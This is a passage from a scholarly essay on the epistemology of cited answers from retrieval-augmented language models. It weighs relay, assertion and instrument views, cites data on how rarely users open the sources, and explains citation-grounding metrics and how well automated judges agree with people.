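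A relay theorist can accept this by weakening the requirement on the source. Fred's belief still depends on Persia's eyesight, which was working well, so perhaps a source needs only reliable contact with the facts. The model would still contribute nothing of its own, but the theorist would have to give up the claim that speakers can pass on only what they know.

The first transmission principle has a counterexample too. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn, Lackey thinks Quinn doesn't come to know it, because no evidence against it would have changed his mind. A user who would accept any answer with a citation is in a similar position, even if the cited author knows the claim is true.

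### Reliability without reasons

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) gives a different reason to think of models as relays. He distinguishes reliably getting things right from reflective knowledge, which requires access to the reasons that make a belief well founded. Someone can accept that transfinite numbers exist because mathematicians have proved it, but only a person who understands the proof can justify the claim in Hila's sense. He argues that language models reliably transmit information that people have already justified, but that the models have no access to the justifications. If their data contain badly reasoned claims, the models will reproduce the errors.

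Hila is writing about training data, and retrieval changes the situation somewhat. The history page may cite the council minutes as its source for the date, and a model with the page in its input can repeat this when the user asks how anyone knows. Hila's argument extends to retrieved documents only if repeating a reason is different from understanding it. That is plausible, since a student can recite a proof without following it.

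Hila also holds that models can't evaluate evidence, but the experiments support this claim less clearly. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the models' stated confidence partly tracked the strength of the support. Hila could reply that reflection requires a system to represent to itself how it reached its conclusions, and that a confidence score doesn't show that it does this.

Hila accepts that most human knowledge also fails his standard. Commuters, for example, drive over a bridge without having examined the engineering standards that keep it up. But he thinks people have a duty to evaluate the sources they rely on, and to reason things through in their own areas of responsibility. An engineer may only relay what she has read about chemistry, but she can justify her claims about the bridge. On Hila's account, a model only relays what it has read, whatever the subject.

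Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, also deny that models testify, but for a social reason. A person who misleads others can lose her reputation, and they think testimony makes sense only among speakers subject to norms of this kind. Generative AI isn't subject to them, so they regard its output as information processing. If they are right, only the website's owner could be testifying in "1932 [2]", and his testimony may not reach the user intact.

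### Choosing what to pass on

Even a system that never changed a word would affect what its users believe, because it selects which words they see. Narayanan and De Cremer (2022), in *“Google Told Me So!” On the Bent Testimony of Search Engine Algorithms*, imagine that Betty asks her friend Ashish whether climate change is real. He silently hands her a stack of articles with the ones he thinks most useful on top. She reads the first few and forms her beliefs from them. Ashish's ordering has influenced what she believes, even though he has asserted nothing about the climate.

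Search engines do much the same, and users rarely look far down the results. Narayanan and De Cremer argue that people therefore treat a high ranking as a recommendation, and the recommendation as an assertion that the page is right. They call this "bent testimony", a term from Regina Rini's work on people who share news stories without making clear whether they endorse them. "Bent" refers to this confusion about what counts as an assertion, so bent testimony can be accurate. Narayanan and De Cremer claim only that users treat search engines as testifiers, not that search engines are testifiers. Habgood-Coote argues in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology* that we should instead think of search engines as classifying information.

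On either account, the selection of sources can suggest something that no author claimed. Suppose nine pages in a RAG system's index date the bridge to 1934 and one dates it to 1932, and the search returns only the 1932 page. The system passes on the page owner's testimony accurately, but a user who sees "1932" may also assume that it is the best-supported date, which the owner never claimed. A relay theorist can fairly say that the system still relayed what one source said, but that doesn't justify the user's assumption.

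### Four ways to use a page

Changes to the wording put more pressure on the relay view. Imagine a tram driver's memoir with the sentence "Trams crossed the Harwick Bridge every day except when the river was in flood." A neighbor's weather diary records that the river was in flood on 12 March 1936. A model with both texts in its input could produce any of these:

- **Quotation:** "Trams crossed the Harwick Bridge every day except when the river was in flood."
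- **Paraphrase:** "Trams used the bridge daily, but not during floods."
- **Summary:** "Trams crossed the bridge every day."
- **Synthesis:** "No trams crossed the bridge on 12 March 1936."

The relay view fits the quotation best, since the driver supplied both the words and the knowledge behind them. But copying someone's words doesn't always preserve their claim. If the memoir had said "My brother liked to pretend that trams crossed the bridge every day," a model could quote the last six words exactly and still attribute to the driver something he thought was false.

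The paraphrase uses new words, but the driver would accept it as what he said. A court interpreter also chooses new words, and the testimony is still the witness's. The model has to do more than copy, and it could make a mistake, but when it paraphrases correctly, the claim still rests on the driver's experience on the trams.

The summary, by contrast, doesn't pass on the driver's knowledge, because he never said that trams crossed every day and knew that they didn't. His evidence counts against the claim. If a user asks about a year without floods, the summary will happen to be right about that year, but she won't have learned the answer from the driver.

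A defender of the relay view can reply that a model may distort a source and still be relaying it. A court interpreter who leaves out "except when the river was in flood" misreports the witness, but she must be reporting him to misreport him. This is a good reply if the question is what job the model is doing. But the relay view was also supposed to explain where the user's justification comes from, and a court that discovered the omission wouldn't treat the shortened sentence as the witness's testimony. If everything a model produces from a document counts as relaying, we can't conclude that the author's evidence supports a claim just because the model relayed it.

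Some garbled messages can still give people knowledge, and Baggio's explanation of the watch case helps show which ones. Suppose the driver wrote that the fare was about fourpence, and the model drops "about". A user who concludes that the fare was less than a shilling (twelve pence) can still know this, because the driver's actual claim supports the same conclusion. A user who concludes from the summary that trams ran on 12 March 1936 has no such support. If she restored the missing words and learned about the flood, she would see that her conclusion is false.

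### Whose testimony is the synthesis?

The synthesis follows from the two texts together, as the date of the last ferry did in the earlier example. It can't be a garbled message, because neither author sent it. The driver may never have seen the diary, and the neighbor wrote nothing about trams. The driver may even misremember working that day, and would then reject the conclusion that his memoir helps to support. The synthesis isn't their joint testimony either, since they never agreed to say anything together, whereas the members of the UN population commission issued a report as a group.

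The relay theorist does better to say that the synthesis is nobody's testimony. On this view, it is a conclusion from what two people said, and the model passed on their claims in combined form. If the synthesis were the model's own testimony, the model would not be a relay. This holds even though Stella's case removes one obstacle to treating the model as a testifier, since a testifier apparently needn't believe what she says.

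This answer raises a problem for users who see only the conclusion. The model's output is the first statement of the claim about 12 March, so the chain of testimony begins there. If the first link in the chain has to know the claim, then the user can know it only if the model does. A relay theorist who thinks that models know nothing must therefore say that a user who simply accepts the answer doesn't know that the trams stopped that day, even though both texts are accurate and the reasoning is valid. Requiring only reliable contact with the facts doesn't help much, since each author had contact with only half of what the conclusion depends on.

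Baggio would accept that the user can know it. He argues that AI systems can start new chains of knowledge, and his clearest example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicted protein structures biologists had long been unable to work out. AlphaFold doesn't answer questions from retrieved pages, but if a system can originate knowledge about proteins, it is hard to see why one couldn't originate knowledge about trams.

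Hila thinks a new hypothesis from a model counts as knowledge only once a person can explain why it holds. That is easy with two short texts and working citations. The user opens both pages, sees that the conclusion follows, and believes it by her own inference from what the driver and the neighbor wrote. The relay view is then right about her premises, which the model only passed on. If the user doesn't check, or can't because the answer combines forty documents, she is relying on the model to have combined the sources correctly, and nothing in them gives her reason to think it did.

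## The view that the output is an instrument reading, not an assertion

The evidence view and the relay view both treat "1932 [2]" as somebody's claim, either the model's or that of the person who wrote the history page. On the instrument view, the output itself is nobody's claim, any more than the number on a bathroom scale is. The argument against the evidence view is short:

1. A model's assertions can be evidence-based only if it makes assertions.
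2. Present-day language models can't make assertions.
3. Putting documents in a model's input doesn't give it that ability.
4. Therefore, retrieval can't make a model's assertions evidence-based.

Most of the dispute is about whether models can assert, which depends on what asserting involves. Some philosophers hold that norms are essential to asserting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes their accounts as normative. The best-developed case against chatbot assertion is based on an account of this kind.

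### Two conditions for asserting

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function, roughly, if its purpose is to be true or informative. A model that has only learned to predict the next token fails this condition, because its outputs may have no purpose beyond being probable. Given "The Harwick Bridge opened in", such a model succeeds if it produces a likely continuation. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, can change this. Butlin and Viebahn think models fine-tuned for correctness, or for groundedness (fit with source material), may meet the condition.

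However, if developers reward a RAG model for groundedness, or agreement with the pages in its input, the function of its outputs may be to describe those pages, not the bridge. Such a model would be working properly if it answered "1934" from a page with a misprint. Even if it were asserting something, the assertion might only be about what is written on the page.

According to Butlin and Viebahn, even these fine-tuned models can't assert, because nobody can sanction them. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that a speaker is open to sanction in this sense only if people keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users can keep track of how often a model is right, and fine-tuning on human ratings may make some models sensitive to people's judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is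 bad for a current model. They suggest that a model would probably have to be conscious, or care about some features of itself or its surroundings, for anything to be bad for it.

They illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when the reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. So people track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but it still doesn't seem to assert anything. The linguist David Schlangen (2025) similarly holds that something isn't a commitment if breaking it can't have consequences.

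One might object that a dying man who names his attacker asserts something, even though he can no longer lose his reputation over a mistake. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that he is still the kind of being for whom losing credibility can be bad. A company can lose customers over its model's errors, but if that makes the output an assertion by proxy, the company is making the assertion, not the model.

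### Completing patterns

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, raise a more basic objection to how models produce text. They describe the process as a walk on a graph. Each token in the vocabulary is a point, and each link between points has a probability that depends on the text so far. The model picks a link at random according to these probabilities, moves to the next token and repeats. If "1932" has a probability of 0.6 and "1934" has 0.2, the model may produce either. On their account, nothing inside the model distinguishes the true continuation from the false one, so what looks like a judgment is only the completion of a pattern. They think adding retrieval makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing."

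The description of the walk is accurate, but it leaves out how the model calculates the probabilities. One could also describe a historian as choosing one word after another, each with some probability, but that wouldn't show that she had failed to weigh the evidence.

Some evidence also suggests that models distinguish truth from falsehood internally. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Other researchers urge caution about reading beliefs into such results, but the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a model marks the difference between true and false statements.

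The remark about retrieval is also too strong if it means that retrieval only makes answers look better. In Kim and colleagues' tests, good passages made GPT-4o's answers more accurate. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the model judges anything, since a thermometer can also be made more accurate without judging the temperature.

### Respect and cooperation

Arguments about the definition of assertion can look like quarrels over a word. When a computer announces a gate change over an airport loudspeaker, passengers learn where to go just as they would from a human announcer, and they may not care whether it counts as an assertion. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, therefore looks for a difference in how knowledge passes from one party to the other. The argument has six steps:

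1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To make assertions, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. Therefore, present-day language models can't make assertions.

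Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person in a conversation is trying to achieve, and to act accordingly. A librarian has it if she keeps in mind that a visitor wants to know the true date the bridge opened, and chooses her answer for that reason.

Almotahari argues from reciprocity that models lack this respect. In a joint activity that relies on cooperation, a person who benefits from her partner's respect ought to return it, since otherwise she is "mooching". If a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect in return. Almotahari holds that they owe it none, and concludes that models have no such respect.

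The argument requires only the ability to cooperate. A bored clerk who reads out correct dates without caring who wants them has that ability, so he is not a counterexample, even though he still seems to assert the dates. The appeal to reciprocity is less secure. Someone who is unsure whether models can assert may be just as unsure whether users owe models anything, and has no obvious reason to settle the moral question first.

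Almotahari doesn't deny that people can learn from models, and suggests that models may be like reliable clocks, which would make them indicators rather than informants. The distinction comes from Edward Craig, who contrasted being told something by a person with being able to tell something by observing them.

### Make-believe and calculators

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) explains why people talk to an indicator as if it were an informant. Nearly every major theory of meaning implies that chatbot output is literally meaningless, because chatbots have no intention to communicate and don't follow the conventions of a language. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

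Users may falsely believe that they are talking to someone. Joseph Weizenbaum concluded this about his secretary after she asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, his early program that imitated a therapist. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was playing make-believe, in which the program's output counted as a character's words. She would then be no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

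Make-believe can also teach people about real things. If someone says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks pocket calculators work this way too. The user treats the marks on the display as an answer to her question, although the calculator doesn't know what a number is. She can trust the answer because the marks reliably correspond to the correct sums. A Ouija board can also spell out words, but they don't reliably correspond to anything she wants to know.

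The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whom Mallory quotes, treats an instrument's outputs as answers to questions that people could pose to it, and considers the instrument reliable insofar as it would tend to answer them correctly. Mallory doubts that a general theory of trust in chatbots is possible, because the systems differ so much. For any given chatbot, it matters how reliable its data are, how much they are distorted on the way to the output, and whether the system favors true sentences over false ones.

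A RAG answer only partly fits this account. Mallory's definition of a chatbot covers systems that generate text and excludes books and tape recordings, which preserve what people have said. The model generates "1932", so by Mallory's standard the output is meaningless outside the game. But a person wrote the sentence on the history page and meant it, so a user who opens the page stops playing the game and reads ordinary testimony.

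### The case for chatbot assertion

Williams and Bayne think the make-believe view treats chatbots too much like calculators. They give several reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. Current chatbots are arguably meant, in part, to inform people. Chatbots also seem to perform different speech acts, since a false sentence counts as an error in reply to a factual question but not in a story that the user requested. And much like people who assert things, chatbots can explain an answer, defend it against a challenge and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

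*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a forum essay, denies that there is any thinker behind a model's text. Readers want to question the person behind a claim, watch her views develop and hold her to her record, and according to the essay a model gives them no one to do this with. A model can reply to follow-up questions, but on this view the replies are only more text.

Williams and Bayne also take the objections seriously. Asserting may require understanding one's words, having beliefs and intentions, keeping track of what the listener thinks, and being subject to norms. They argue that the objections mostly show that models have these features only partly. They compare models with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may barely grasp what a zoo is or what her listener already knows, but she isn't just making noise. They call what she does proto-assertion,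 which is related to assertion roughly as toddling is to walking.

Williams and Bayne place chatbots in the same category, though with different strengths. A model trained only on text may partly understand "red", as a blind person can, and it may have states that resemble beliefs. Its ability to reason about other minds is brittle. The model meets two of the three requirements for sanction, but so does the thermometer with the button. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks nearly everything else. For example, it can't explain or defend a reading.

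Some philosophers, including Green and Michel, reject partial assertion, holding that asserting, like promising, is not a matter of degree. A critic could add that people treat "zoo!" as nearly an assertion because the child will grow into a full speaker, whereas a model's weights don't change after training. But what the child does with the word today doesn't seem to depend on her future. Marsili proposes a different compromise, in which machine output satisfies some conceptions of assertion more fully than others. This would explain why models can seem both to assert and not to assert.

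If Williams and Bayne are right, the argument against the evidence view is too quick. Retrieval might bring a model closer to asserting, because a system with the history page in its input can point to the page when a user asks how it knows. The comparison with instruments would still hold, because people can use full assertions as readings too. If a colleague is right about train times nine times out of ten, you can rely on that record without treating his word as a guarantee.

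### The cited answer as an annotated index

On the instrument view, a cited answer gives the reader evidence. She can use it like an annotated index, in which "[2]" is where to look and "1932" is the date she should find there. If she opens the page, her belief rests on the page and her own reading of it, so a misreported date wastes a minute of her time but doesn't mislead her.

She can also use the answer as she would a gauge reading, without opening any sources. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the system outputs "1932" with probability 0.8 if the bridge opened in 1932 and with probability 0.05 if it opened in 1934. The likelihood ratio is 16, so even odds between the two years become 16 to 1 in favor of 1932. The sentence on the history page had a likelihood ratio of 30. If she has seen both, she shouldn't multiply 16 by 30 to get odds of 480 to 1, because the model probably took its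 answer from that page. Once she has read the page, the answer adds little evidence.

Opening the cited page won't reveal pages the search missed that give a different date. The quality of an index depends on its coverage, which a reader can't check by following its entries.

### How often readers open the sources

The best evidence on what readers do comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025), which used browsing data that 900 American adults had agreed to share. The data covered 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. Search Engine Roundtable reports that 18% of the searches produced an AI-generated summary and that 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

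People clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% against 16%).

The comparisons don't prove that summaries caused the differences, because Google may show summaries for questions that need less reading anyway. The 1% figure doesn't depend on any comparison, but it includes many searches where a mistake would hardly matter. People may check more often when they ask about a drug dose, or when they use a research tool instead of a search engine.

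Newer figures come from marketing firms and deserve less weight. One agency, Focus Digital, reports that readers click 5.78% of the citations they see across six systems, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's summaries. This rate is per citation, while Pew's is per visit. If an answer has three citations and clicks on them are independent, the chance that a reader opens at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0578)³, or about 16%. That is far above Pew's figure, but most readers would still open none.

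Two other reports measure how many searches end without a click. Dombrowski's *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior* (2026) puts the share at nearly half, while Search Logistics' *Zero Click Search Statistics* puts it at 68% for the United States, up from 60.45% in 2024. Neither figure separates searches that returned cited answers from other searches, and someone checking a spelling has no reason to click.

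A cited answer can direct readers to its sources, but most people seem to read it like a gauge, without checking the sources. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since people also trust thermometers without inspecting them. But they have reasons for trusting thermometers that they may not have for trusting a RAG system.

### What it takes to trust a reading unchecked

One such reason is calibration. Teknologisk Institut's *ASL F200 calibration certificate 2022*, from a Danish testing institute, records how technicians checked one thermometer. They compared its probe with a reference probe beside it in liquid baths, and used the ice point to check it at 0 °C. The certificate applies only to that thermometer.

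The equivalent for a RAG system would be an error rate on questions with independently established answers. It would have to be measured on the whole system, because changing the documents can change the answers even when the weights stay the same, as in Lewis and colleagues' test on world leaders. Thermometers can lose accuracy in harsh conditions without visible signs, so their owners recalibrate them. Similarly, an old error rate may no longer apply to a system that searches the web, because the documents change every day.

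A system's average accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a system is right about 95% of famous bridges and 60% of obscure ones, and nine questions in ten are about famous bridges. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but the relevant figure for a question about the obscure Harwick Bridge is 60%. A wrong answer is also often worse than a bad temperature reading. A thermometer that is off by half a degree is still useful for most purposes, but a wrong name or date may be no help, and it looks the same as a correct one.

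*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law article, applies two tests to language models as tools for interpreting legal texts. The first is whether the method gives consistent results, and the article finds that the published results are brittle and often arbitrary. The second is whether the method measures what its supporters claim. A method can pass the first test and still fail the second. For example, a RAG system could return "1934" every time because ten websites had copied the same misprint.

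What a reading measures depends partly on the question the user takes it to answer. Mallory notes that the marks on a calculator mean something different to someone using it upside down to spell words. Similarly, the output "1932 [2]" can answer either when the bridge opened or what year the history page gives. A system could be highly reliable on the second question and poor on the first, so its error rate on one doesn't show how far a reader can trust the same output as an answer to the other.

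## Attributability, evidential support and truth

Developers often call an answer "grounded" without saying whether they mean that it matches its source or that it is true. The word covers three different standards. A statement is attributable if a named source, read in context, says or implies it. It has evidential support if the source makes it probable, given what else the reader knows. It is true if things are as it says.

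### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a statement S as attributable to a source if an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to the source, S". For example, a hearer would agree with "According to the history page, the Harwick Bridge opened in 1932" because the page gives that year.

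The full definition has four conditions. First, the system must supply the source along with the statement. Second, the statement must be clear in its context. Third, when spelled out in full, it must be a declarative sentence that makes sense without the surrounding conversation. Fourth, a generic hearer must affirm the "according to" sentence "with a chosen level of confidence".

Spelling out the statement matters because systems often answer in fragments. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old." A reader can't check this reply until it is expanded to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The full statement is attributable to a paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968, even though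 the paragraph never mentions his age at the time. Likewise, the statement that the ferry last crossed in 1930 is attributable to the history page and the page about boats taken together.

It is less clear how much background knowledge the hearer may use. If a source lists the running times of three films, a system might add them up and report that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Because of such edge cases, Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each example. They told the annotators to reject any statement that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details. They also hid the source until the annotators had decided whether the statement was clear, since people who can see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in the statement.

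The test doesn't assess the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures. They also deliberately avoid judging whether statements are factual.

### Meeting one standard without the others

Evidential support depends on how reliable the source is and on what else the reader knows. Given the history page's likelihood ratio of 30, a reader who begins with even odds should end up about 97% confident in 1932. But a reader who has strong evidence for 1934, and begins at 100 to 1 against 1932, should end up only about 23% confident. Both readers have the same page, so 1932 is equally attributable to it in each case.

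Suppose the bridge in fact opened on Tuesday, 5 July 1932. Each claim in this table except the one in the first row meets exactly one standard.

| Claim | Cited source | Attributable? | Evidentially supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | The history page, whose owner took the year from council minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1934. | A website that gives 1934, but whose owner fills in missing dates at random | Yes | No | No |
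| The bridge opened in 1932. | A history of the town that never mentions the opening | No | No | Yes |
| The bridge opened on 4 July 1932. | A reliable newspaper of 2 July 1932, announcing that the bridge will open on Monday, 4 July | No | Yes | No |

The newspaper in the last row came out before the opening, so it can only report a plan. A strict hearer would therefore reject "According to the newspaper, the bridge opened on 4 July." But if 95 out of 100 such announcements come true, this one makes it 95% probable that the bridge opened on that date. In this case, heavy rain delayed the ceremony by a day. Anyone who reads about the delay in Wednesday's paper no longer has evidential support for 4 July, even though Saturday's paper hasn't changed.

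Which standard matters depends on what one wants to show. Someone who holds the relay view mainly needs attributability, because a relay only has to report its source correctly. Someone who holds the evidence view needs evidential support, and someone who reads the output like a gauge needs to know how often it is true.

Published evaluations often blur these standards. Menick and colleagues told GopherCite's raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, so the same quotation could support an answer for one rater but not for a better-informed one. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) measures what it calls factual accuracy by comparing each claim with the cited page, so a claim that repeats a misprint on that page would pass. *CompareDR* (2026) separates the standards by having its automated checker give one verdict on whether the original citation supports the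 claim and another on whether all the available evidence does.

### How evaluators score attributability

Most evaluations divide an answer into statements, pair each statement with its citations, and ask a model whether the cited text supports it. ALCE, Gao and colleagues' benchmark for answers with citations, treats each sentence as one statement. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) instead has a language model extract separate claims and check each one against the citations next to it. How the answer is divided can change its score. Suppose a system writes "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £90,000" and cites a page that gives only the year. The answer scores 0 if it is treated as one sentence and one half if it is treated as two claims.

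ALCE checks support with an entailment classifier, a model trained to predict whether one text implies another. Let φ(passage, sentence) be 1 if the classifier predicts that the passage implies the sentence, and 0 otherwise. ALCE then computes two scores.

A sentence's **citation recall** is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, imply it, and 0 otherwise. An answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences.

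An answer's **citation precision** is the average score of its citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. A citation c for a sentence s is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and the sentence's other citations imply s.

For example, suppose a system has four documents. Document 1 is the town history that never mentions the opening, document 2 is the history page, document 3 is the page about boats, and document 4 is the tram driver's memoir. It writes four sentences:

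| Sentence | Documents cited | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932. | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The ferry made its last crossing in 1930. | 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Trams crossed the bridge every day. | 4 | 0 | None |
| The bridge made the town richer. | None | 0 | None |

The answer's citation recall is 0.5, because two of its four sentences have a recall of 1. Its citation precision is 0.6, because three of its five citations score 1. In the first sentence, document 2 is enough on its own, so document 1 is irrelevant. The ferry sentence needs both of its documents, so both score 1. The memoir makes an exception for floods, so it doesn't imply that trams crossed every day. The last sentence may well be true, but its recall is 0 because it has no citation.

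These scores would be the same if the history page had the wrong year. Gao and colleagues write that citation recall "entails a well-supported and truthful answer", but the formula doesn't depend on whether the passages are true. They do measure correctness separately, and they show that a benchmark needs to, because a system that copies the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores. This shows up in ALCE's other scores only because the copied text is much longer than a human answer and scores poorly for fluency. If the system copies just the first two sentences, it scores poorly for correctness instead.

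### What entailment misses

Suppose the history page had read "The bridge probably opened in 1932." A strict judge would reject "The bridge opened in 1932" because it leaves out the source's uncertainty. Judges differ on how much overstatement to allow. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about borderline overstatements.

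A score of 0 or 1 also can't represent evidence that makes a claim only somewhat more likely. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a finer scale, with labels for passages that lean toward or against a claim without settling it. They searched the web for passages about 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had examined. About half of the passages either took no clear position or weren't enough to settle the claim. Evaluators who label such passages only as supporting or not supporting lose much of what a reader would want to know.

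A system can also turn someone's reported claim into a finding. Suppose a page contains the sentence "The mayor told reporters that the bridge had cost twice its budget", and the system writes "The bridge cost twice its budget". A careful judge would notice the change, but a hurried one might accept it, because people use "according to" loosely. If one of ALCE's 100-word passages begins partway through a long statement by the mayor, however, his claim appears there as plain fact. The classifier would then be right that the passage implies it, and even a careful judge would have to open the full page to see whose claim it was.

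Claims that need several sources are also easy to misjudge. ALCE joins the cited passages before checking them, so it can give full credit to the sentence about the ferry's last crossing. But Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had the resources to check only the first passage cited for each sentence. Under that rule, the ferry sentence could be rated as partially supported at best, which earns half a point.

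ALCE also mishandles partial support. Suppose "The bridge opened in 1932 and carried trams" cites a history page that gives only the year and a guidebook that gives both facts. The formula counts the history page as irrelevant because it can't support the whole sentence and the guidebook can do so alone. Human raters would say the history page partially supports the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which makes the automatic precision score too low.

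### Sufficient context

Checking entailment requires an answer, but Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, propose a test that requires only the question and the documents. A question has sufficient context if there is some plausible answer given the information in the documents. "Plausible" here means the right sort of answer, such as a year for a question about when something happened.

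The history page, unlike the town history, is sufficient for answering when the bridge opened. The two pages about the bridge and the ferry are together sufficient for answering when the ferry stopped. But documents must contain the links between facts, so learning that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to answer where Bob was born. Contradictory documents can also be insufficient, so adding a page that gives 1934 may make sufficient context insufficient.

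Documents can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong. Joren and colleagues allow this because they want a test that works while a system is running, when nobody has the correct answer to compare with. The test therefore checks whether the documents contain a definite answer, so a website with random dates can pass it just as the council minutes can.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, applied the test correctly to 93% of 115 cases that people had labeled. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from several datasets. The stronger models they tested still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from the models' weights, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In some cases, an incomplete document supplied the one fact a model was missing. Many true answers therefore lacked adequate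 support in the documents, and models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient.

### How well automated judges agree with people

Thakur and colleagues made one of the largest comparisons. They took answers from 45 entries in the 2024 round of the TREC evaluation and had people and GPT-4o label whether the cited passages gave full, partial or no support. On the 6,742 passages that people judged without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the two sets of labels matched 56% of the time.

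Some of that agreement is due to chance. Given how often GPT-4o and the human judges used each label, they would have matched about 34% of the time even if their judgments were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o was also more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the human judges.

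But the human labels contained errors too. Another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human judges, and agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. The original judges had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage. At other times they found full support in a passage that had none, perhaps because they already knew the topic. GPT-4o's mistakes included confusing police with security specialists and ignoring the end of a sentence.

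A judge who knows that the bridge opened in 1932 may likewise approve a citation to a page that never mentions it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations across 25 subjects, from Amtrak to Bhutanese music, to limit the effect of knowing any one subject well.

The disagreement persists with newer models. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items from four datasets. The models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.832) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). They matched the human labels 93% and 88% of the time on short factual claims, but only 58% and 63% of the time on the hardest dataset. Two models that agree may be making the same mistakes. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific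 Synthesis* (2026) argues that taking a vote doesn't solve this problem, because without some human labels there is no way to check whether the majority is right.

Cheaper scorers can fail badly on new material. Ding and colleagues measured how often a scorer would rank a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. One entailment classifier got 0.90 on short claims, the best of the eight scorers they tested, but 0.53 on a dataset of long answers. It was the best again on a different dataset of long answers, at 0.80, so answer length doesn't explain the failure. Opus 4.8 was steadier, ranging from 0.73 to 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of items.

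Other studies report much better agreement. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini reached kappas of 0.788 to 0.879 against the majority vote of three people. Those people also agreed strongly with one another, which suggests that the categories were clear, and a majority vote removes some individual errors. In the multimodal search audit, the automated judges agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of a smaller set, so the automated judges did about as well as a second person would. No single accuracy figure applies to all automated judges, because accuracy depends on how hard the claims are and how carefully people labeled them.

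### What a high grounding score licenses

If evaluators have tested their judge on similar answers, a high score is a good reason to expect that a reader who opens the citations will usually find the claims there. The score is also useful for comparing systems. In Thakur and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the systems similarly, though they often disagreed about individual sentences.

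The exact score is less reliable because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose it approves 98% of the claims that their sources support and 50% of those that they don't. If it approves 90% of a system's claims, the share that is actually supported is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or about 83%. This correction requires human labels to estimate the judge's error rates.

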